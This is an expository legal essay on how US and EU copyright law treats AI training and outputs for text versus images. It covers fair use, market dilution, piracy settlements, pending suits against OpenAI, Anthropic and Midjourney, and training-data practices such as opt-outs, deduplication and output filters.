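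In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office took a middle position. It thought training would often be transformative but placed uses on a spectrum, with noncommercial research at one end and, at the other, models trained on pirated works that produce unrestricted content competing with those works. The Department dismisses the report's reasoning on market harm as "threadbare" and says courts owe it no deference.

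### Why the nature of the work matters less than expected

The second fair use factor, the nature of the work, gives creative works more protection than factual ones, so a claim over a novel or a painting should be stronger than one over a news report or a product photograph. This favours images only to the extent that the images in dispute are more often creative than the texts. A documentary photograph of a flood would have some of the same weakness as an article about it.

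The factor has had little influence on the results so far. Alsup and Chhabria both thought it favoured the authors, whose books were highly expressive, but ruled for the developer on training. In the *Ross* trial court, the nature of the headnotes favoured Ross, as Ballard Spahr (2025) explains, but Thomson Reuters won.

### Market dilution

Market harm, the fourth fair use factor, is much more likely to decide a case. Courts usually ask whether people will use the defendant's version instead of buying the original. Under the broader theory of market dilution, a model harms authors by flooding their market with competing works, even when none of those works copies theirs.

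Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey* that this kind of harm could often defeat fair use. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had barely raised the argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it. The Copyright Office had endorsed the theory a month earlier, using romance novels as an example, and added that outputs in a similar style could also cause harm. Alsup disagreed. He compared the complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria replied that a model can produce far more competing books than any pupil could.

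Suppose, for example, that readers buy a million romance novels a year across 10,000 comparable titles, or an average of 100 copies per title. If publishers add 10,000 generated titles that readers like equally, and total sales stay the same, the average falls to 50. The original authors lose half their sales even if no generated book shares a sentence, plot or character with theirs.

The U.S. Department of Justice objects that this loss has nothing to do with copyright. Nobody owns the romance genre, so a new romance that takes no protected expression is lawful competition. The Department points out that, as a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that if dilution counted, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for every book she wrote afterward. The law professor Edward Lee (2025), whose article on dilution the Department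 cites, also told the Senate that Chhabria's suggestion was wrong.

The best reply is that dilution would not give anyone ownership of a genre. A developer needs fair use only because it has copied entire protected works, and section 107 requires courts to consider the effect of that copying on the market. A person who writes a romance without copying anything needs no defence. Didion's typing is also an odd comparison, because one writer learning from Hemingway could hardly have harmed his market.

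Causation is harder for the authors to prove. Without any one novel among the millions of works in its training set, a model could probably write romances just as well, so that novel's author cannot easily show that copying it caused any loss. Sag's brief calls copyright's individual rights a poor fit for such collective harms. It cites a 2026 paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable*, whose title describes a similar difficulty for pictures. The Supreme Court has allowed courts to ask what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did, which partly avoids this problem. But the harm would then depend on the combined effect of millions of works, and it is unclear how much any one owner could claim for it. Law360's *IP Notebook* calls dilution an "unsettled" theory.

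### Whether stock images or genre fiction make the better case

Stock photographers can probably show dilution more easily than novelists can. A designer who needs a picture of a smiling office worker usually doesn't care who took it. If the designer generates one instead, the agency loses a possible licence, even if no one is selling generated pictures in bulk. An agency could look for this effect by comparing its sales of generic subjects with its sales of pictures that a model cannot replace, such as photographs of yesterday's football match.

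Novels are less interchangeable. Many readers follow a particular author or series, so a famous writer may lose very few sales. New writers are more exposed because readers have to find them among all the other books on sale. Chhabria drew the same distinction, suggesting that generated books might not hurt Agatha Christie's sales but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Someone trying to prove the second effect would have to estimate how many books an unnoticed writer would otherwise have sold.

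However, the photographers' stronger evidence has less to do with what copyright protects. The designer wanted an office worker, a desk and a bright background, which a court would filter out as unprotected. A reader who chooses a generated spy novel may want suspense and a satisfying plot, which are also general. But a model may have learned much of its skill at them from how particular authors put sentences and scenes together. More interchangeable works are easier to replace, but less of their value is likely to come from protected expression.

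Dilution therefore reverses much of the ranking that filtering produced. The painter of the generic knight and the author of a conventional romance have weak claims over outputs, but they would be among those dilution hurts most. A court that accepted the dilution theory would probably find stock images the stronger case on the facts, though one that required some link to protected expression would have more reason to listen to the novelists.

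### Lost licence fees

Owners also argue that unlicensed training costs them the fee a developer would otherwise have paid. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this. If the use is fair, the owner was never entitled to a fee, so counting the missing fee as harm assumes the use is unfair. In the *Ross* trial court, Judge Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its own data for training.

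Sag also objects on practical grounds that licensing can't cover the billions of works that the most capable language models need. Deals with owners of large, valuable collections cover only a small fraction of the text. The Department worries that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, although it takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

The practical objection is weaker for pictures. Stock agencies have already gathered the rights to enormous numbers of captioned images for other purposes, and Adobe trained its Firefly image generator mostly on pictures from its own stock library. A court willing to consider lost licences would therefore find a more developed market for image training than for training on old blog posts, for example. Publishers of scientific journals hold similar collections of text.

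### Why pirated books became a separate claim

Anthropic won on training in *Bartz* but still faced a potentially ruinous trial over its pirated copies. It had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but keeping the pirated ones in a permanent general library was not. Anthropic had kept books in that library even after deciding not to train on them, so training could not justify all the copies.

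In *Kadrey*, Chhabria instead considered Meta's downloads of pirated books together with their purpose of training a model. File-sharing software can upload pieces of a file while downloading it, and he left open a claim that Meta had distributed books to others this way. Sag prefers to treat the source of the books as part of market harm rather than as a separate use, and Lee told the Senate that Alsup was wrong about piracy. The Copyright Office would count the knowing use of pirated works against a developer but not treat it as decisive.

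Alsup's approach has the advantage of consistency, as the Department's own statement helps to show. If courts must examine every use separately, acquiring a book is as distinct from training on it as training is from producing an output. The Department acknowledges that acquisition, training and output may each raise different legal questions, and defends only the training. A developer can't easily ask a court to ignore later outputs because they are separate from training, but excuse earlier piracy because it led to training.

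The money at stake came from statutory damages, which let an owner recover without proving a loss. They range from $750 to $150,000 per work, and the highest amounts are reserved for wilful infringement. The eventual class covered about 480,000 books, so the minimum would have been about $360 million and the theoretical maximum about $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

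The settlement is a misleading benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material, although Mills calls it one. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and the remaining dispute was over how Anthropic had obtained and kept the books. A developer that bought and scanned its books would have much less reason to settle for $3,000 a book. The settlement also covers only past conduct and does not release claims over outputs.

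Owners of pictures would find it difficult to bring a similar case. Publishers usually sell books, so a developer that wants millions of free copies may turn to a pirate library. Photographers and illustrators often display their work on open websites, where a developer can download it without using a pirate library. The *Bartz* class also included only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time, and an American photographer who has not registered before the infringement usually cannot get statutory damages. That photographer would have to prove an actual loss or a share of the developer's profits, and either might be almost nothing for one picture among two billion.

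## Reading the pending cases

Five pending American disputes test the difference between text and image claims. The text cases are the consolidated litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York and music publishers' dispute with Anthropic over song lyrics. The image cases are against Midjourney, Stability AI and other makers of image generators.

If the outcome depends mostly on what remains after courts filter out unprotected material, the strongest claims over outputs should involve famous characters and complete lyrics, and the weakest should involve news facts and standard product photographs. Each group includes both text and images, so this forecast would be wrong if image claims did better in both. A judge could also decide any of these cases on fair use, or on whether the company or its user made the copy, and we would learn little from such a ruling about how the medium affects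 a claim.

### News articles

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Judge Sidney Stein has handled these and similar suits together since April 2025. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of news publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. About six million of them are *Times* articles from 1928 to 2024.

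Filtering would remove much more from some of these articles than from others. OpenAI has pointed to a set of sports results from 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of snow totals in Colorado. These resemble the telephone listings in *Feist*, and even an exact copy might take nothing protected. But OpenAI chose examples that are easy for its side. Filtering an ordinary news story removes the facts and the quotations from other people but leaves the reporter's wording, and a long feature may retain almost as much protected material as a chapter of a memoir.

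The publishers' evidence about outputs is weak. Verbatim matches in ordinary ChatGPT conversations were rare and short, and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the longest anyone identified were 29 and 43 words. Copyright could cover 43 words of a reporter's own prose, but a court might find that copying so few words is not infringement.

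Experts for several of the publishers also tried to make the models reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that the public cannot use. OpenAI says they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each article they obtained any part of, which is under 44 words of a 1,000-word article. That average could include a few articles that came out nearly whole, which would support much stronger claims than the rest.

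For now, the publishers are pressing their output claims only against Microsoft. PPC Land reports that they consider the output claim against OpenAI premature until Stein rules on a pending motion for sanctions. Their motion against OpenAI therefore concerns how the company acquired and used the articles, which means comparing the articles with training files rather than with answers.

The *Times* and the *Daily News* group seek judgment only on articles for which at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A 500-word story contains 498 three-word sequences, so about 400 would have to match. That many matches could hardly be a coincidence, although a few such as "the mayor said" would prove nothing. The publishers also remove quoted material before comparing, so they aren't relying on words that may belong to someone else.

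Another dispute concerns web pages that the system retrieves while answering a question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, told the court that training was probably fair use but fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A claim over retrieved pages depends heavily on what the answer repeats. It may be easier to prove where the matching text came from than in a claim over memorized text, since the system's records could show which page it used.

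The final briefs were due on 6 November 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). On the same day, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. He had not ruled by 11 November, when Hendrix described the case.

A ruling that ChatGPT infringed merely by restating news facts in new words would contradict the forecast. It would also be hard to reconcile with Stein's own 2025 decision on summaries of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting. A ruling that ChatGPT infringed by copying sentences would fit the forecast, because those sentences contain the reporter's expression.

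### Novels

The authors' claims in the New York litigation involve 212 books, mostly fiction, by writers such as George R. R. Martin, John Grisham and Jodi Picoult. OpenAI responded to them in a separate *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its expert found 14 exact or nearly exact matches in 95 million outputs. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The authors found 31 matches in a larger sample of 108 million conversations.

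The authors' expert got longer matches by asking the models to continue passages from the books. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest match was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI emphasizes that this is only 0.62% of the novel, but *The Nation* infringed by quoting a smaller share, about 300 words (0.15%) of a manuscript of roughly 200,000. Filtering out what copyright doesn't protect would also leave almost all of the 1,899 words, since Martin invented the events as well as writing the sentences.

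An expert working for the authors obtained this extract by using the book's own text as a prompt. That makes it poor evidence that ordinary users receive such passages, though it is still good evidence that a model memorized part of the novel.

The low numbers from ordinary conversations partly reflect OpenAI's safeguards. The company removes duplicates from its training data and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether a sequence probably belongs to a stored set. The set contains passages that OpenAI's tests found the models likely to repeat. The fourteen matches occurred with these protections in place, so the underlying models may have memorized much more.

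OpenAI also says that a model learns "the grass is always greener" because the phrase appears in many documents, and that it can learn a much-quoted passage from a novel for the same reason. According to OpenAI, nothing in the initial training lets the model distinguish proverbs from such passages. The high probability a model assigns to a phrase therefore does not show that the phrase is common language.

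The authors framed their own motion so that it does not depend on any output resembling their books. Authors Guild's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) seeks judgment on 194 works for downloading from the pirate library LibGen and other sources, copying for training, and distributing copies. The authors also allege that the models reproduce their books for users, but nearly all the details are redacted in the public version.

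In October 2025 OpenAI tried to keep outputs out of the case, arguing that they would add another theory of infringement and make the exchange of evidence more burdensome (Weld, 2025, *OpenAI Says Copyright Case Isn't About AI Outputs*). Later that month Stein let the claim over summaries continue. A final ruling that a short outline of *A Game of Thrones* infringed would extend protection further than *Nichols* supports, but a ruling against a detailed retelling would not.

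The plaintiffs also cite posts by an OpenAI researcher who worked on writing quality. In 2025 he wrote that his "research mission" was for the company's models to write the last two books of Martin's unfinished series. The plaintiffs use this to argue that OpenAI trained its models to replace human writers.

A model-written ending to Martin's series would be the closest text equivalent to a new picture of a film character. It might repeat none of his sentences, but it would have to use his characters, their histories and their relationships in detail. If a court found that such a book infringed, as the *Rocky* decision suggests it could, the text claim would succeed for much the same reason as an image claim over a character.

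### Song lyrics

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*, their case covers 499 works, including songs by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys. The publishers claim that Anthropic copied the lyrics in training and in Claude's answers.

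Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) distinguishes between Claude outputs that users got by directly requesting a song's lyrics and those they got with other kinds of prompt. The publishers also complain about supposedly new lyrics that Claude based on their songs.

The short-phrases rule does not exclude a whole song lyric from copyright. It would exclude the title and perhaps a hook of a few words. Under *Acuff-Rose*, a familiar saying would also be free to use, even as the central line of a song. That would leave several verses and a chorus, whose author usually had about as much creative freedom as a poet.

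The shortness of lyrics may even help the publishers, because Claude can return a complete lyric in one answer. An output with 250 words of a 300-word song would contain 83% of it, whereas more than 1,750 words made up less than 1% of *A Game of Thrones*. As with a photograph, one output can contain the entire lyric, and a judge can compare the two side by side.

The publishers should therefore be able to prove substantial similarity wherever Claude returned most of a lyric. This will be much harder for the supposedly new songs, because a court would disregard theme, mood and stock rhymes. The publishers would need to identify particular lines or a distinctive sequence that Claude had kept. They also argue that new songs dilute the market for existing ones, but that argument concerns fair use and does not require the songs to be similar.

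Who typed the prompts also matters here. Law360 reported that in December 2025 Anthropic asked a judge to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs from their investigators' tests. An investigator's test can show what Claude could produce, but not how often other users received lyrics. Anthropic could also argue that the publishers can't object to a copy their own agents requested.

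Current outputs may reveal less copying than older ones. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain safeguards against reproducing lyrics. Two months later Judge Eumi Lee denied the publishers a preliminary injunction because she thought money could compensate them for any harm. The safeguards reduce the risk of future copying, but they are not a defense for earlier copies.

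Both sides have asked Lee for summary judgment. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic argues that training on the lyrics was transformative because it helped "Claude understand human language". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists the hearing for 21 October 2026. It was originally set for 15 July.

In January 2026 the publishers filed a second suit alleging that Anthropic downloaded pirated lyrics through the file-sharing system BitTorrent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). That claim does not depend on whether Claude ever repeated a lyric.

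The original case is one of the best available tests of whether the medium matters. If the publishers lost because complete lyrics were too short to protect, or because a word-for-word copy was not similar enough, the forecast would be badly wrong. If they won their claim over outputs, a text claim would have succeeded about as easily as an image claim should.

### Midjourney's pictures of characters

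Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in 2025 over characters including Superman, Scooby-Doo, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson, Yoda and Darth Vader. The studios allege that Midjourney trained its models on pictures of the characters and lets users create new pictures of them by typing prompts (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*).

A court would filter out the characters' names, poses, backgrounds and general types. Anyone may draw a tall villain in a black cape, but Darth Vader's mask and helmet are protected expression. Enough protected expression would remain in each character for the studios to prove similarity when an image clearly resembles it. Their claims would be weaker when the resemblance is vague, as with a small green creature that has large ears but a different face.

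Midjourney relies mainly on fair use. It also alleges that the studios have "unclean hands", a defence based on a claimant's own misconduct, because they themselves downloaded and copied millions of images without licences. It has asked for evidence of how the studios use AI, which it says could show that the industry regards training on copyrighted work as fair. This evidence would not change how closely Midjourney's images resemble characters such as Yoda. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some of the information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, and Midjourney asked for a review of that decision.

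On 29 September 2026 the same court approved an agreement on how Midjourney will hand over its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes the order. Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a copy, on storage they control, of all the image and video data used for its video model and for versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The transfer includes captions and any embeddings that Midjourney kept. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios may question that person.

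These files matter mostly to the claim over training copies, since the studios do not need them to prove that two pictures look alike. But the captions could also help prove copying in fact. If the data contains thousands of pictures with "Yoda" in the caption, Midjourney could hardly argue that a user who typed only that name was responsible for the likeness. The captions would also show how the model learned to connect the name with the character's appearance, which is how the Snoopy problem arises.

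The most surprising result in any of the five disputes would be a finding that recognizable pictures of these characters were not substantially similar. Infringement is the expected finding, but it would not prove that image claims are generally stronger unless claims over pictures without characters also did well.

### Whether the company or the user made the copy

Midjourney produces pictures and Claude produces lyrics only when a user asks, so the companies can argue that the user did the copying. A company that made a copy itself is directly liable for it. Contributory liability applies when a company helps or encourages someone else to infringe. Vicarious liability, which the authors claim against Microsoft, requires the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it.

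Direct infringement generally requires volitional conduct, which roughly means that the company caused the copying instead of merely providing equipment. The owner of a self-service photocopier usually isn't liable for what customers copy, because the customers choose the page and press the button. But those customers also bring the original, whereas someone who types "Yoda" or a song title into a company's model provides only a name, which anyone may use, and the model supplies the protected expression.

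This is a strong argument for direct liability in both the Midjourney and the lyrics cases. It would be weaker if the user had uploaded a film still or pasted in half the song. The medium makes little difference, since a person can supply most of a picture as easily as most of a text.

The publishers have also tried to hold Anthropic responsible for infringement by users. Lee dismissed that claim in March 2025 because they had not adequately alleged that third-party users infringed or that Anthropic knew of it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025). In October she let an amended version continue, ruling that the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and benefited financially, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She did not decide whether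 those allegations were true.

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court limited contributory liability for internet service providers. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists the decision among the year's most important. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court ruled for Cox, so relying on a company's knowledge alone is now riskier for claimants.

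In July 2026 Midjourney used this decision to ask for judgment on the studios' contributory infringement claim. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading the decision and that they could still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending before Judge Kronstadt in mid-October, PayAuthors reported.

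Midjourney trained the model that draws the characters, whereas Cox, an internet provider, had no part in making the songs its customers shared. This difference is better evidence that Midjourney made the copies itself than that it wanted its users to infringe. Advertising that featured Yoda, or a public gallery promoting users' pictures of him, would be better evidence of intent.

If Midjourney wins the motion, the studios will lose one claim but can still pursue their direct claim. Anthropic could use the Supreme Court's decision in a similar way, because Lee's October ruling relied partly on the allegation of knowledge. The publishers' motion for summary judgment avoids this problem because it concerns only direct infringement.

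A broad victory for the companies on contributory liability would hurt the owners of both lyrics and characters. It would matter much less to authors and photographers who are suing over training copies, because no user took part in making those copies.

### Illustrations

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is a proposed class action that artists filed in January 2023. It continues against Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art website DeviantArt. The artists also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which can cover some misleading uses of a name or a distinctive look.

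The artists' output claims will depend on which pictures they choose, since imitation of a general style will probably not be enough. Sarah Andersen, whose name is on the case, draws a comic strip with a recurring character. If a model reproduced that character, she could have a much stronger claim than a landscape painter would.

A character that appears in fewer training pictures than Yoda might be harder to get from the model. The legal test would be the same, but Andersen could have more trouble finding an output that met it.

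Claims about training also suit a class action better than claims about outputs. A court might use much of the same evidence to decide whether a developer copied thousands of artists' pictures into its files. It would have to compare many outputs with many originals to decide whether the outputs infringed. The claim that the model's weights contain copies falls between these two. Judge William Orrick let it continue in 2024, but the artists will need evidence of what the model can reproduce, and a few memorized pictures would not prove the claim for every artist.

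Orrick has postponed the case twice in 2026. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and Orrick will consider class certification and summary judgment together on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). There is no trial date. Orrick told the parties not to expect further delays.

The image companies Midjourney and Runway have already submitted a brief supporting OpenAI in the New York dispute over text, as Hendrix notes. Stein's ruling there would not bind Orrick in California, but it could influence how Orrick approaches training.

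If the artists proved infringement by showing only a shared style, the forecast would be wrong, and image claims would have an advantage that text claims lack. A win based on a close copy of one illustration would fit the forecast.

### Car photographs

Evox Productions, an automotive photography company, is suing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in federal court in California. It alleges that they used at least 100,000 of its car photographs to train image generators, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

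Filtering would remove more from these pictures than from most others, because the manufacturer designed the car and photographers usually show cars from a few standard angles. A court that followed *Ets-Hokin* could therefore give each photograph only thin protection. Evox might still own the exact lighting, reflections and framing, but it could not stop a model from producing a new picture of the same car.

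This weakness matters less in a suit over training copies, which normally contain the complete photograph. The standard subject could help the defendants argue fair use, but it does not mean that they copied nothing protected.

At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages for 100,000 photographs would come to $75 million. Evox would get that much only if it had registered the photographs in time and the court counted each one as a separate work. The news publishers face a similar dispute in New York, where PPC Land reports that they want damages for each article rather than each newspaper issue.

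If Evox later relies on outputs, its case over pictures will be useful to compare with the music publishers' case over lyrics. The medium differs, but a new image of a standard car should also contain much less protected expression than a complete lyric. If Evox won over an image of a merely similar car while the publishers lost over a complete verse, medium would matter more than the earlier cases suggest. A win for Evox over a near-duplicate would be unsurprising, because even thin protection forbids near-duplicates.

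### How much each claim depends on similar outputs

The table orders the claims from those that require a similar output to those that do not. The forecasts cover copying and similarity, but not fair use. The current position includes only rulings, filings and allegations.

| Claim | Need for a similar output | Current position | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studios against Midjourney over pictures of characters | Complete | The studios allege copying; the motion on contributory liability was pending in mid-October | Very likely to prove similarity for clear likenesses |
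| Music publishers against Anthropic over lyrics in answers | Complete | Lee let the claims over users' outputs continue in 2025; both sides seek summary judgment | Likely to succeed for most or all of a lyric, but not for most new songs |
| Authors against OpenAI over summaries | Complete | Stein found the claim plausible in 2025 | Uncertain; stronger for detailed retellings of fiction |
| News publishers against Microsoft over text in answers | Complete | Summary judgment motions await a ruling | Weak for restated facts, stronger for copied wording |
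| Artists against image companies over copies in the weights | Partial, since outputs are evidence of what the weights contain | Orrick let the claim continue in 2024; the next major hearing is in September 2027 | Possible for memorized pictures, difficult for a whole class |
| Authors, publishers, artists and Evox over training copies | Low, since outputs mainly affect fair use | The claimants allege copying of complete works; OpenAI does not dispute using at least one of the authors' books for its motion | Copying should be easy to prove for text and pictures |
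| Authors and music publishers over pirated downloads | None | Stein has the authors' motion; the music publishers have filed a second suit | The medium should make almost no difference |

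## Setting rules for training data

Claims over training copies don't depend on what a model produces, so a developer has to deal with them before training starts. The developer has to decide what to exclude, what to license, how to honour opt-outs, what to record, which duplicates to remove and what to block at output. The legal rules on these choices are rarely specific to one medium, but the tools for following them work very differently on text and images.

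### What to exclude

Pirated material is the obvious thing to exclude, especially since Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. For books, the developer can start with a list of known sources, such as LibGen and Books3. No such list would cover most unauthorized copies of pictures, because people usually post them on ordinary blogs or social networks, among millions of lawful pictures. Blocking pirate sites therefore removes far more unauthorized copies of novels than of photographs.

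Some developers may also want to exclude a particular work wherever it appears. For a novel, software can search the training data for long passages from the book, which finds complete copies and long quotations but misses paraphrases. For a photograph, it can search for near-duplicates. Neither search finds a new picture of a character in a different pose. The developer could delete every picture with "Snoopy" in the caption, but many pictures of Snoopy have captions that don't name him or have no caption at all. Deleting every picture in which a classifier detects Snoopy would also remove many family photographs that include a Snoopy T-shirt.

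### Licensing news and licensing characters

Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a developer that licenses news is paying mainly for the reporters' wording, a steady supply of new articles and access to pages behind a paywall. Under an agreement announced in December 2023, the German publisher Axel Springer supplies OpenAI with articles for training and for ChatGPT's answers about current events, with links to the originals. Amazon's 2025 agreement with the *New York Times* also covers training and the display of summaries and short excerpts.

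Licences for characters deal more with outputs. In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced an agreement to let users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters. The agreement excluded the actors' faces and voices. A character's owner has good reason to negotiate such details because a video of the character doing something offensive could damage the brand even if it replaced no sales. A newspaper has more reason to worry that readers will accept a chatbot's answer and never visit the newspaper's site.

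Copyright owners also differ in bargaining power. If one newspaper refuses a licence, the developer can often get the same facts from another, but only Disney can license Yoda. An exclusive investigation is harder to replace than a report on a football match, so some news publishers have much more bargaining power than others.

Neither kind of licence necessarily covers every right in a file. A newspaper's web page may include an agency photograph that the newspaper has no right to license for training. A photograph of a child dressed as Darth Vader involves the photographer's rights as well as Disney's. Companies publish so few of the terms that the deals are hard to compare in more detail, a problem the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions.

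### How to honour an opt-out

The EU's text-and-data-mining exception, which OpenAI relied on in *GEMA*, applies only if the developer has lawful access to a work and the owner has not opted out. For works online, the opt-out normally has to be machine-readable.

A German case shows how a photographer can fail this requirement. Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which publishes image datasets, over a photograph on a stock agency's website. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, but they did not qualify as an opt-out because they were written in ordinary prose. According to the law firm Garrigues, the standard that came out of the case is that software must be able to detect the opt-out and act on it without human interpretation.

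The most established machine-readable signal is robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website. It suits a newspaper, which controls its own site, but a photographer's pictures are often on sites controlled by agencies, customers and social networks. If 39 of 40 websites showing a picture block a crawler, the crawler can still collect it from the fortieth.

An opt-out stored in a picture file's metadata would stay with each copy unless someone removed it. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, has asked EU officials to recognize IPTC metadata, a standard way to store information such as the photographer's name in the file. But platforms routinely strip out metadata when they compress pictures, according to *Copyright & AI*, an article from the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project. The German technology association Bitkom (2026) adds that publishers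 often remove it too. Both groups have an interest in giving AI companies fewer signals to follow. They are right about this weakness, but it isn't a reason to ignore the metadata that survives.

A fingerprint is harder to lose because software calculates it from the work itself. In July 2026, a study for the European Commission found that an EU-wide opt-out registry was feasible (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). The study proposed starting with a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* quotes the study's finding that fingerprints survive new file names, format conversions and near-identical copying. A crawler could therefore recognize the photographer's picture on the fortieth website.

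The registry would still have gaps. A fingerprint of one *Peanuts* strip would not match a new drawing of Snoopy, and a fingerprint of a whole article would be unlikely to match a paraphrase. The registry also would not determine who owns a work, so a person could opt out someone else's picture. STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* gives the academic publishers' objection that the system would be expensive and would not ensure that AI companies obey it.

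A developer could adopt part of this idea without waiting for a registry. It already needs software that finds near-duplicate pictures, so it could apply an opt-out on one copy to every matching copy. Some opt-outs would be mistaken or fraudulent, but losing a few thousand usable pictures out of two billion would make very little difference.

### What to record

Without records, a developer can't prove that it followed its own policy. For each item, it should keep the web address, the date, any opt-out it found then, the licence if there was one, and a fingerprint. For pictures, it should also keep the captions, which Midjourney must include in the data it gives the film studios. For text, it should record which document each passage came from, because the same paragraph may appear in a novel and in a review that quotes it. A product that fetches web pages while answering needs a separate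 log of those pages.

Owners need a way to use these records. The UK Government reports that some respondents to the UK consultation proposed publishing a list of datasets and giving details about individual works on request. Technology companies replied that disclosing every work would be expensive, partly because works often lack reliable metadata.

A search by content would avoid much of this problem. A photographer could upload a picture, and the developer could look for near-duplicates in its training files. A novelist could search for a distinctive sentence. The studios would need a classifier again, because a search using one picture of Bart Simpson would find only copies of that picture.

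### Which duplicates to remove

Models are more likely to memorize items they see repeatedly, so removing duplicates reduces the risk of copied outputs. The simplest method calculates a short code from each file and keeps only one file for each code. This only works on exact copies, because adding one comma to an article changes its code.

To find near-duplicates of a text, software can compare the short word sequences in two documents:

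similarity = number of sequences in both documents / number of sequences in either document

Suppose two versions of a 500-word news story each contain 498 different three-word sequences and share 450 of them. Their similarity is 450/(498 + 498 − 450), or 0.82, so a developer that deletes matches above 0.8 would keep only one version. If a paraphrase shares only 20 sequences with the original, its similarity is 0.02 and it stays in the data. An essay that quotes 300 words of a novel also stays, because the quotation is a tiny part of the novel. To find the quotation, the developer would have to look for repeated passages as well as repeated documents.

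For pictures, the software compares embeddings or fingerprints, which can identify a photograph even after someone has resized or slightly recoloured it. Because of the Snoopy problem, this comparison does much less to prevent the copying of characters.

Removing duplicates is no defence to a claim over training copies, because the developer still has the one copy it kept.

### What to block at output

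Output filters can stop copied material before it reaches the user. The example below runs three simple filters on the six sample outputs:

- The text filter blocks an output if 50 consecutive tokens match a text in its index.
- The image-matching filter blocks a picture that is nearly identical to one in its index.
- The character classifier blocks a picture if it recognizes a character on its list.

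The indexes contain all the claimants' works, and the list includes the famous cartoon character.

| Sample | Should it be blocked? | Text filter | Image-matching filter | Character classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stock sentence | No | Allows it, at about 16 tokens | Not used | Not used |
| B. 300 words of a novel | Yes | Blocks it | Not used | Not used |
| C. Detailed plot summary | Uncertain | Allows it | Not used | Not used |
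| D. Generic knight | No | Not used | Allows it at a strict setting | Allows it |
| E. Cartoon character in a new pose | Yes | Not used | Misses it | Blocks it |
| F. Near-duplicate photograph | Yes | Not used | Blocks it | Misses it |

Together the filters handle every sample correctly except possibly C. This result is flattering, because the example gives each filter nearly ideal conditions.

The text filter is easy to defeat. Sample B is about 400 tokens long, and changing eight evenly spaced tokens would leave no unchanged run of 50 tokens. A reader would hardly notice the changes, and a court would still see a copy of the passage. An image generator could also draw a book page with all 300 words on it, which the text filter would not check unless the system first converted the picture to text.

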